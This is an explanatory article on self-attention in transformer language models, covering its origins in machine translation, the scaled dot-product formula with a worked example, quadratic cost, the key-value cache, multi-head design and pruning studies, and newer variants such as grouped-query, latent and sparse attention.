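# Self-attention, attention heads and positional encoding in transformer language models, and what attention weights explain

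## What is attention in a language model for?

Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one place in a text to another. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. Nearly all prominent language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still describes the transformer as the dominant architecture and the one behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

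Predicting one token at a time is enough to handle whole passages, because the probability of a passage is a product of such predictions:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps so that the network assigns higher probability to the tokens that came next in a large body of text. To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's output, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

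### From tokens to a prediction

The network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Later steps have to add any information that depends on the surrounding words.

Those steps take place in a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and neither overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it on. The residual stream is this running sum: one vector per token position, which begins as the embedding and collects the output of every layer. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i when it enters a layer of a GPT-style model, the layer does the following:

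x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + FeedForward(x′ᵢ)

Real models also rescale the vector before each part, a step called normalisation that these formulas omit. After the last layer, another learned matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the whole computation in a single notation.

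Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and a good deal of the research on transformers relies on this. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Because the final vector is a sum, the score of a predicted token can also be split into separate shares, one from the embedding and one from each part of each layer. These shares cover only direct effects. An early layer can matter a great deal by changing what later layers compute, while adding almost nothing directly to the final score.

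### The division of labour

In the two formulas above, the attention part takes in the vectors at every position up to i, and the feed-forward part takes in the vector at position i alone. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, specify a small network that acts on "each position separately and identically":

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

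In the original transformer, the feed-forward network expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 numbers. Barez and colleagues associate feed-forward layers with transforming information and recalling facts, and attention with routing information between positions and combining it.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model can only predict the next token from the present one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding any number of feed-forward layers would not change this, because the output at each position would still depend only on the token at that position.

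Without attention, a transformer would have to predict the next word from the current token alone, which is a severe handicap even for easy sentences. After "The keys to the old cabinet", the next word should be "are", but a model with access only to "cabinet" would tend to favour "is". Attention can add information from the position of "keys" to the residual stream at "cabinet", where subsequent feed-forward layers can use it. The vector at a token's position therefore soon stops describing only that token, and by the second layer, attention is already drawing on vectors that include information from elsewhere in the text.

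Some recent models use *linear attention*, which condenses the earlier text into a state of fixed size and updates that state as the text goes on, instead of comparing the current token with each earlier one. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) deals with hybrids, which use linear attention in some layers to reduce computation and keep full attention in the rest to preserve retrieval from long texts. Hybrids change how information moves between positions, but their feed-forward layers still work on one position at a time.

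### Where attention came from

Attention is older than the transformer and was first used to fix a problem in machine translation. In 2014, the new neural translation systems used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update a single hidden vector at each step: hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). One network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and a second network, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector. The vector had the same number of values whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations got rapidly worse as sentences grew longer.

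Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. Their encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for every source word. Before the decoder produces output word i, a small network scores each hⱼ against the decoder's current state. A softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum

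cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The decoder therefore gets a new summary of the source for each word it produces. The weights vary smoothly, so ordinary training could adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model, without anyone labeling which French word corresponds to which English one.

The experiment compared this model with a plain encoder–decoder on English-to-French translation, using the same data and training procedure for both. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures their overlap with human reference translations. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the plain model scored 17.82 and the attention model scored 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the attention model's encoder had two recurrent networks,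 one for each reading direction, while the plain model's had one. But the results across sentence lengths fit the bottleneck explanation well. The plain model's scores fell steeply on long sentences, while those of the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words held up even at 50 words and beyond.

One of the test sentences defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The plain model translated the beginning correctly but ended with a phrase that means "based on his state of health". The attention model kept the meaning to the end. However, Moses, an established system that used stored phrase pairs, still scored higher on the full test set, with 33.30 against 28.45, even after the attention model had trained for longer. The attention model narrowly beat Moses only on sentences whose words were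 all in its vocabulary.

Early attention models still used recurrence, which was slow. A recurrent network needs the previous state hₜ₋₁ before it can compute hₜ, so it must process the positions of a sentence one at a time, however many processors are available. Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence in their transformer. Its positions attend to other positions of the same text (hence *self-attention*), and during training the model can process all of them at once. Distance also matters less, because a single attention layer connects the first word directly to the fiftieth, while a recurrent network needs 49 successive updates to carry information between them. On English-to-German translation, the largest version scored 28.4 BLEU, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

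The design had two drawbacks. Attention compares all pairs of positions, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). A text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Dropping recurrence also removed the model's built-in record of word order, so Vaswani and colleagues had to add a separate signal for position.

### Encoders and decoders

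Like earlier translation systems, the 2017 transformer had two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Each position in the encoder could attend to the entire source sentence. Each position in the decoder could attend to the source and to the output so far, but not to later output positions. Most later language models kept only one of the two parts.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) designed Google's BERT, an encoder, so that every token's vector would reflect the words on both sides of it. This rules out ordinary next-token training, because with several layers of two-way attention, the answer would leak into the position that is supposed to predict it. Instead, they chose 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a blank marker, and trained the model to restore the originals. Such a model is good at classifying sentences or finding an answer in a passage, but it has no natural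 way of writing a text from left to right.

OpenAI's GPT models are decoders with no link to a separate encoder. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a single pass over a training text can predict the next token at every position without using that token. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as the first GPT to compare the two. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, this BERT averaged 79.6 and GPT averaged 75.1. They credited BERT's attention to both earlier and later positions, though the models' training tasks also differed. Decoders still became the standard design for general-purpose models because they can generate text.

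Many early studies of attention examined BERT, so they may report patterns that cannot occur in GPT, such as a token attending to the word after it.

### Pictures of attention, and ways to check them

Attention weights are easy to inspect because there is one for each token, none is negative, and they sum to 1. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted theirs as grids, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay along the diagonal, and the exceptions made linguistic sense. French reverses the word order of "European Economic Area", so the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", and the weights for the next French words moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. The weight for the "l'" of "l'homme" was split between "the" and "man", and a translator needs the noun to choose the French article.

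Bahdanau and colleagues offered these grids as an "intuitive way to inspect" the model, and took a large weight as a sign that a source word had been important for the output. Others also came to treat attention as a way to interpret models. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of self-attention, and Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication" of how important its vector is. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, agree that attention shows something about how a model works, but deny that this makes it a good explanation of a prediction. This dispute began in 2019. The grids alone could not settle it, because they show that the weights match a bilingual reader's expectations but not that the translation depended on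 those weights.

Testing whether a model's output depends on some part of the input or the model requires an intervention, usually *ablation*, which means removing or blanking out that part and measuring how the output changes. An experimenter can delete one token and see how far the probability of the original prediction drops, or set the output of one attention component to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because a component's neutral state is not necessarily zero. A common alternative is to substitute the component's average output.

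Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what information it handles. To find that out, researchers often look for *features*, directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable properties, such as a text being in French. They can search for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few of them. A penalty in training discourages it from using many at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small models such as Pythia-70M. People or other models then label each direction by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues warn that features can duplicate one another, and that a specific feature can absorb a more general one, which then fails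 to activate where it should.

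## How does an attention layer decide which tokens to draw on?

Each attention layer has several heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with different learned parameters. A head scores positions, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation model. These are the attention weights that researchers plot and test.

Vaswani and colleagues replaced that model's small scoring network with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors component by component and adds up the results. The two methods take a similar amount of work in theory, but dot products are much faster in practice because a computer can calculate many of them at once as a single matrix multiplication.

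### One head, step by step

The head starts from xᵢ, the residual stream at position i, and multiplies it by three matrices of learned parameters:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ

kᵢ = W_K xᵢ

vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It sets the weights by comparing one position's query with the keys of others, then uses those weights to add up the values. All three vectors are much shorter than the residual stream vector xᵢ. In GPT-3, xᵢ has 12,288 components, while each query, key and value has 128 (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*). A head therefore compares positions on only a small part of what the residual stream contains.

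Using separate matrices for queries and keys allows the score from position i to position j to differ from the score from j to i. With a single matrix, the two scores would be equal, and each position would tend to match itself. The third matrix, which produces the values, lets a head find a token by one property and copy another. In "The keys to the old cabinet", for instance, a head could find "keys" because it is a noun and copy the information that it is plural.

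Next, the head computes a score for each pair of positions:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the number of components in a query or key. The score is high when the query and key point in similar directions, and in that case longer vectors give a higher score.

In a GPT-style model, the head then applies the causal mask. It adds a number mᵢⱼ to each score, which is 0 if j ≤ i and −∞ if j > i. The softmax turns the masked scores of each query into weights:

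αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ + mᵢᵣ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions r. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later positions get a weight of zero and add nothing to the denominator. The head applies the mask before the softmax because later tokens would otherwise change the other weights through the denominator, even if their own weights were then set to zero. In training, this would leak information about the tokens that the model has to predict.

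Finally, the head adds up the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Another learned matrix converts the outputs of the layer's heads back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to xᵢ. If the rows of three matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and M holds the mask, the whole calculation up to zᵢ fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + M) V

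Meta's Llama models still use this formula, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026). The models normalise the residual stream first and rotate the queries and keys to encode position, but the other steps are the same.

### A worked example

In a small example, a head with two-dimensional vectors processes a text of three tokens. The third token's query is (2, 0), and the causal mask lets that token attend to all three tokens, including itself. Because dₖ = 2, the head divides each dot product by √2 ≈ 1.41.

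| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 | (1, 0) | (0.187, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.182) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.768) |

The exponentials sum to 22.03, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights. Adding the last column gives the output, about (0.187, 0.949). The query's second component is 0, so only the first component of each key affects the score. Token 3's score is twice token 1's, but its weight is about four times as large because the softmax exponentiates the scores.

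Token 2 has about a quarter of token 1's weight (0.045 against 0.187), but its value vector is four times as long, so the vector it contributes is almost as long as token 1's (0.182 against 0.187). A plot of the weights would make token 2 look nearly irrelevant. Some later measures of attention correct for this by including the length of the value vector.

Chedid makes a related point about changes in the weights. If an amount δ of weight moves from token b to token a and everything else stays fixed, the output changes by

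Δz = δ(vₐ − v_b)

Moving 0.1 of the weight from token 3 to token 2 changes the output by (0, 0.3). If the two tokens had the same value vector, the output would not change. Even a change in the head's output may not affect the prediction, because later layers may not respond to it. So a large weight does not by itself show that the token strongly influenced the prediction.

### Why divide by the square root of the dimension?

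The factor √dₖ comes from a simple calculation about random vectors. Suppose that all components of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product is a sum of dₖ products qᵣkᵣ. Each product has mean E[qᵣ]E[kᵣ] = 0 and variance E[qᵣ²]E[kᵣ²] = 1. The products are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

Var(q · k) = Σᵣ Var(qᵣkᵣ) = dₖ

The standard deviation of the dot product is therefore √dₖ, which is 8 for the original transformer's 64-component keys and about 11.3 for GPT-3's. Dividing the dot product by √dₖ brings its standard deviation back to 1, whatever the dimension.

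Without this division, a head whose keys have many components would give nearly all its weight to one token from the start of training. For two random keys with 128 components and the same query, the difference between the unscaled scores has a standard deviation of √256 = 16. A typical gap of 16 gives one key e¹⁶ (almost nine million) times the weight of the other. After scaling, the gap is 1.41 and the ratio is about 4.

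Such extreme weights are hard to correct, because training changes parameters in proportion to derivatives. The derivative of a weight α with respect to its own score is

∂α/∂s = α(1 − α)

*Escaping the Gradient Vanishing* (2021) gives 0.25 as the maximum derivative of an attention weight α with respect to its own score, reached when α is one half. When one weight is almost exactly 1 and the others are almost exactly 0, the derivative is nearly 0, so training can hardly move the head away from a token that got the highest weight by chance.

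Vaswani and colleagues presented this only as a suspicion. Their evidence was that unscaled dot products did about as well as a scoring network when dₖ was small but worse when it was large. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention* (2023) examined the distributions directly and found that the softmax of unscaled dot products bunches up near 0 even with 16 components. It also notes that dot products can become large for reasons other than dimension, and dividing by √dₖ does not correct for these.

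The derivation describes an untrained head better than a trained one, because training is supposed to make some queries match some keys, so they are no longer independent. The scaling mainly gives training a reasonable starting point and doesn't limit what a head can learn. A model can cancel any constant factor by making its query or key vectors longer, as Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) remark about the choice of normalisation in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. A trained head can therefore still put almost all its weight on one token.

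### Positions compete for weight

The weights of one query add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. In the worked example, removing token 3 raises token 1's weight from 0.187 to 0.804, even though token 1's key, value and score don't change. Long texts can lower a token's weight. A token with a score of 2.83 has most of the weight in the example, but next to 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 it would get less than 2%.

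The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

αᵢⱼ / αᵢᵣ = exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵣ)

If every score in the example were 10 lower, the weights would be the same. In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) use this property to keep the exponentials manageable by first subtracting the largest score from every score. The same property makes attention plots harder to interpret, because a weight of 0.768 can mean that a key matched the query well, or that it matched badly and the rest matched even worse.

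Because its weights must sum to 1, a head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. If all the scores are equal, each of the i available positions gets a weight of 1/i, and the output is the average of their values. Many trained heads instead put most of their weight on one token, usually the first in the text, regardless of that token's meaning. This token is called an attention sink.

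OpenAI changed the softmax itself in its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator, so that it can "pay no attention to any tokens". With such a bias b, the weights become

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ))

where r runs over the positions that the mask allows. In the worked example, b = 3.09 would add about 22 to the denominator and so halve all three weights, leaving half of the total unassigned. When b is far above all the scores, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

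Standard weights have the form of probabilities, and Chedid examines when they can justifiably be treated as such. One can always define αᵢⱼ as the probability that position j is the source of the information position i needs, and the head's output is then the expectation of the value vector. Showing that these are the probabilities Bayes' rule would give requires further assumptions, including a statistical model in which queries follow Gaussian distributions. Whether trained transformers meet such conditions is an open question. Under either interpretation, the head always returns a weighted average instead of choosing one source, and this average can be a vector that no single token had as its value. Vaswani and colleagues saw this blurring as a drawback of attention, and gave each layer several heads partly to counteract it.

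### Why cost grows with the square of the length

A head scores every allowed pair of positions. With a causal mask, a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 such pairs, because the first position attends to one position, the second to two, and so on. That makes 500,500 pairs for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000, so ten times the text needs about 100 times as many scores. The feed-forward parts, which treat each position separately, need only ten times as much work. Each score takes dₖ multiplications, and every head in every layer computes its own scores. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, or 9,216 heads.

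The computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, but this hardly mattered in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that the computation is proportional to n²d in one attention layer and to nd² in one recurrent layer, where n is the number of tokens and d is the size of the vector at each position. Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d. Their base model had d = 512, and few sentences in a translation test are that long. When a model processes a book or a large collection of code, n can be much larger than d, and attention then takes more computation than recurrence.

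FlashAttention, a widely used method, reduces the memory that attention needs without changing the result. It processes the scores in blocks and updates the softmax as it goes, so it never has to store the full table of weights (*KVSeal*, 2026). It still compares every pair of tokens.

It is unclear whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid most of the comparisons. In September 2026, Haverbeck and colleagues proved that no algorithm substantially faster than quadratic can guarantee even a rough approximation of attention for all inputs, once the vectors pass a modest threshold in dimension and size. Their proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any program must be at deciding whether a logical formula can be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) recounts that by November, AI-based work had produced two disproofs of the ordinary exponential time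 hypothesis. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so the strong version is false too. The proof by Haverbeck and colleagues therefore no longer establishes its conclusion, although the conclusion could still be true.

Huang and Chen give a quadratic lower bound on the time needed to compute attention, assuming the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which concerns the search for a pair of perpendicular vectors in two large sets. This hypothesis follows from the strong exponential time hypothesis but could be true even if that one is false. The bound applies when the dimension of the keys grows with the length of the text, however slowly.

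For keys of fixed dimension, Huang and Chen found an algorithm that runs in less than quadratic time. Its running time grows roughly as n to the power 2 − 2/(⌊dₖ/2⌋ + 1), so the advantage shrinks quickly as the dimension rises. With two or three dimensions, as in the worked example, the time grows almost in proportion to n. For GPT-3's 128 dimensions, the exponent is about 1.97, barely below 2.

Most practical shortcuts for attention skip some of the comparisons between tokens. In the gpt-oss models, every other layer lets each position attend only within a window of 128 tokens, so the computation in those layers grows in proportion to the text's length. The layers in between keep full attention, so information from far back can still reach the current position.

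### What the model keeps while it writes

It would be wasteful to process the whole text again for every token that a model generates. The causal mask makes this unnecessary. Earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so their residual streams, and with them their keys and values, stay the same when the text grows. The model can compute each key and value once and keep it in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. (An encoder such as BERT could not do this, because there a new word may change the vectors of all the others.)

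At each step, every head computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token and adds the key and value to its cache. It compares the new query with all the cached keys and uses the results to take a weighted sum of the cached values. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that old queries are no longer needed, because only the newest position needs an output. With a cache, the number of comparisons for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text so far, but the total over a whole text is the same quadratic number.

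The cache can become very large. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

2 · L · h · d · n · w

where L is the number of layers, h the number of heads with their own keys and values in each layer, d the number of components in each key or value, n the number of tokens and w the number of bytes per component. The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 components per vector, at 2 bytes each, which comes to 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens takes up 328, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the model's own parameters.

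The size of the cache also slows generation. A model can process a prompt in parallel, but for each new token it has to read the entire cache from memory. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) identified this reading as the bottleneck. Singh calculates that when every head has its own keys and values, attention over cached 16-bit numbers performs about one arithmetic operation per byte read. Nvidia's H100 processor can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its computing power is idle. Serving many users at once does not help with this step, because each conversation has its own cache.

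Shazeer shrank the cache by having all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values while keeping separate queries, at a small loss in quality. Many current models instead use several sets, each shared by a group of heads. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if every head had its own set. The cache takes less than half as much memory per token as that of the older and much smaller Llama-2-13B, whose heads don't share sets.

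Other methods delete part of the cache, some of them using attention weights to choose what to delete. H2O, one of the methods in Singh's survey, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, on the assumption that the model will continue to need them. But a later question may be about a token that has received little attention, and the model cannot recover it after deletion. Singh warns that on tasks where the answer may be anywhere in the text, performance drops suddenly rather than gradually as more of the cache is deleted. The Quest method avoids this problem by keeping the whole cache and reading only a selected part of it at each step, which saves time but not memory.

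## Why does each layer have several heads, and are they all needed?

A head gives each position only one set of weights, and it applies them to the whole of every value vector. This causes trouble when a position needs unrelated information from two places. After "Last year, the keys to the old cabinet", the next word should be "were", so the model needs the plural from "keys" and the past tense from "year" (where an earlier layer may have added the information from "Last"). Suppose that a head's values have two components, one for number (1 for plural, −1 for singular) and one for time (1 for past, 0 for words unrelated to time). The value at "keys" is (1, 0) and the value at "year" is (−1, 1), because "year" is singular. If the head divides its weight equally, it returns

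0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (−1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

and the information about number has cancelled out. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (0.8, 0.1), which recovers the number but almost loses the tense. With two heads there is no conflict. One head can put its weight on "keys" and have values that contain only number, while the other puts its weight on "year" and has values that contain only time. A model could also do the two lookups in successive layers, but layers have to run one after another, and heads in the same layer run side by side.

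### Several small heads for the price of a large one

Extra heads would be expensive if each were as large as the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues instead divided the size of the residual stream, d, by the number of heads, h, so that each head works with vectors of dₖ = d/h components. Their base model has d = 512 and 8 heads of 64 components. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, which gives a vector of 512 numbers again, and multiplies it by the output matrix W_O:

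Attention output at i = W_O [zᵢ¹; zᵢ²; …; zᵢʰ]

The superscripts number the heads. Each head has three matrices with d · d/h parameters each, and W_O has d², so the parameters of the layer add up to

h · 3 · d · (d/h) + d² = 4d²

Splitting an attention layer into more heads doesn't change its number of parameters, because each head becomes proportionally smaller. With d = 512, the layer has 1,048,576 parameters whether it has one head of 512 components or eight of 64. In GPT-3, the total is about 604 million per attention layer. Computing the scores also takes the same number of multiplications, since eight dot products of 64 components require as many as one of 512. Only the number of attention weights grows, because eight heads compute eight weights for each pair of positions.

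Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while keeping computation constant, so more heads meant smaller heads. On their English-to-German development set, one head gave 24.9 BLEU, eight and sixteen heads both gave 25.8, and 32 heads gave 25.4. A single head was clearly worse than eight or sixteen, and very small heads also lost some quality.

### What each head adds

The output matrix looks like a step that blends the heads together, but it doesn't have to be read that way. If one cuts W_O into h blocks of columns, one for each head, the product becomes a sum:

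W_O [zᵢ¹; …; zᵢʰ] = W_O¹ zᵢ¹ + … + W_Oʰ zᵢʰ

Each head therefore adds its own vector to the residual stream, and no head in a layer affects what the others in that layer compute. Elhage and colleagues used this to rewrite a head in terms of the residual stream alone. Leaving out the head's number, and substituting the definitions of the query, key and value, gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √dₖ

head output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

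The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK map, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the OV map, which determines what the head writes to the residual stream when it attends to a token. For example, a head might use the QK map to find the noun "keys" and the OV map to copy its grammatical number. A plot of attention weights shows the result of the QK map but nothing about the OV map.

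In this account, queries and keys have no fixed meaning separately, because the scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves every score unchanged. Many models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the product also depends on that distance.

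The two maps are large matrices with low rank, meaning they respond to only a few independent directions. In GPT-3, each is 12,288 × 12,288 but has a rank of at most 128. This may explain why both one large head and many tiny ones did worse in the translation test. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) studies a task in which queries and keys must encode relations between items. Success depended mainly on the total number of key components in the layer. Spreading them over several heads reduced interference between relations, but heads with too few components were limited by their low rank.

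### Removing heads

The layer's output is a sum with one term per head, so an experimenter can remove a head by deleting its term. Two groups did this in 2019 and found that trained models still worked well without many of their heads.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, worked on the encoder of a translation model, which had 48 heads. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a number from 0 to 1, and trained the model to translate well with as few open gates as possible. A plain count of open gates (the L₀ penalty) is useless for training, because it jumps from one whole number to the next and so has no helpful derivative. They therefore made the gates random, with an adjustable probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the expected number of open ones:

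loss = translation loss + λ Σₐ P(gₐ ≠ 0)

Here gₐ is the gate of head a, and a larger λ closes more gates. The decoder's parameters stayed fixed so that it could not compensate for the deleted encoder heads. On English-to-Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring token, were removed last.

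In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained models without retraining them. When they deleted the 96 encoder heads of a translation model one at a time, only 8 deletions changed its BLEU score significantly, and half of those improved it. They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those estimated to be least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's before performance fell noticeably. Voita and colleagues were able to remove many more, 79% of encoder heads, probably in part because the remaining heads could adjust during pruning.

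These results can make heads seem more dispensable than they are. If two heads do the same job, deleting either one has little effect, even if the model needs one of them. BLEU scores a whole test set, so it may barely change when a model loses a head that matters for one rare construction. Heads that a trained model can do without may also have been useful during training. Michel and colleagues found early evidence that training dynamics account for some of the benefit of having several heads. The reduction in model size was also modest. In an encoder with the original transformer's dimensions, attention has about a third of each layer's parameters, so removing 38 of 48 heads removes about a quarter of the layers' parameters.

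Both studies also used small models with narrow tasks, whereas a large decoder has to handle many more kinds of text. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests a theoretical reason why this could matter. It analyses a simplified attention layer in which the relevant token depends on a few hidden features. With H heads and F features, about H − F heads could be removed without a significant loss, leaving roughly one per feature. The surplus heads attended to irrelevant tokens and added noise. A softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, equivalent to OpenAI's learned bias when b = 0, reduced this noise. If real models behave similarly, the number of dispensable heads depends on how many different things the model has to look up for its task, so a figure from a translation encoder is weak evidence about a general-purpose model.

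Redundancy among heads seems less clear-cut in large decoders. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* discusses work by Nam and colleagues (2025), who trained gates on the heads of Llama 3 models to separate those that help with a task from those that interfere. They found that a head's effect depends on the context and on which other heads are active. A large model's heads therefore probably can't be sorted into necessary and superfluous groups that hold for every use.

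### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Designers of current models have generally kept many query heads and saved on keys and values instead. The sharing of keys and values within groups of heads, as in Llama-3-70B, is called grouped-query attention. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a review of new model designs, classes it as standard scaled dot-product attention. For query head a in group g, the weights are

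αᵢⱼᵃ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢᵃ · kⱼᵍ / √dₖ)

Eight query heads that share their keys still have eight different queries, so they compute eight different tables of attention weights. Their OV maps also differ, because each head keeps its own block of the output matrix even though the group shares W_V. A researcher can read the attention weights of such a layer exactly as in the 2017 design.

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token. A matrix W_C produces this vector, and each head has two matrices, A and B, that expand it again:

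cⱼ = W_C xⱼ

kⱼᵃ = Aᵃ cⱼ

vⱼᵃ = Bᵃ cⱼ

The cache needs to hold only cⱼ. The model does not even have to rebuild the old keys, because

qᵢᵃ · (Aᵃ cⱼ) = ((Aᵃ)ᵀ qᵢᵃ) · cⱼ

and it can therefore apply the matrix once to the new query and compare the result directly with all the compressed vectors. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists a cache of 27 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes) for the architecture of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 24 latent-attention layers. That comes to 576 two-byte numbers per layer. GPT-3's 96 heads, with separate keys and values of 128 components, need 24,576. Compression limits what the keys and values can contain, but each head still computes a weight for every earlier token, so the full table exists here too.

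### Selecting tokens before attending to them

Grouped-query and latent attention shrink the cache without reducing the number of comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces the comparisons as well. It adds an indexer, a set of small extra heads that gives every earlier position a rough score, and the main heads then attend only to the positions with the highest scores. The indexer computes

Iᵢⱼ = Σₐ wᵢᵃ · max(0, uᵢᵃ · eⱼ)

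where uᵢᵃ is the query of indexer head a, eⱼ is a key that all the indexer's heads share, and wᵢᵃ is a factor that the layer computes from xᵢ. Let Tᵢ be the set of selected positions, which has at most 2,048 members in several models from late 2026. The main heads apply the softmax within this set:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ∈Tᵢ exp(sᵢᵣ) if j is in Tᵢ, and αᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise

At the end of a text of 1,048,576 tokens, each main head computes 2,048 scores for the newest token, 512 times fewer than with full attention. The indexer still goes through every earlier position, so the total work still grows with the square of the length, though each comparison takes less computation. Unlike H2O, the method doesn't delete anything. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that earlier tokens remain available for selection at the next step.

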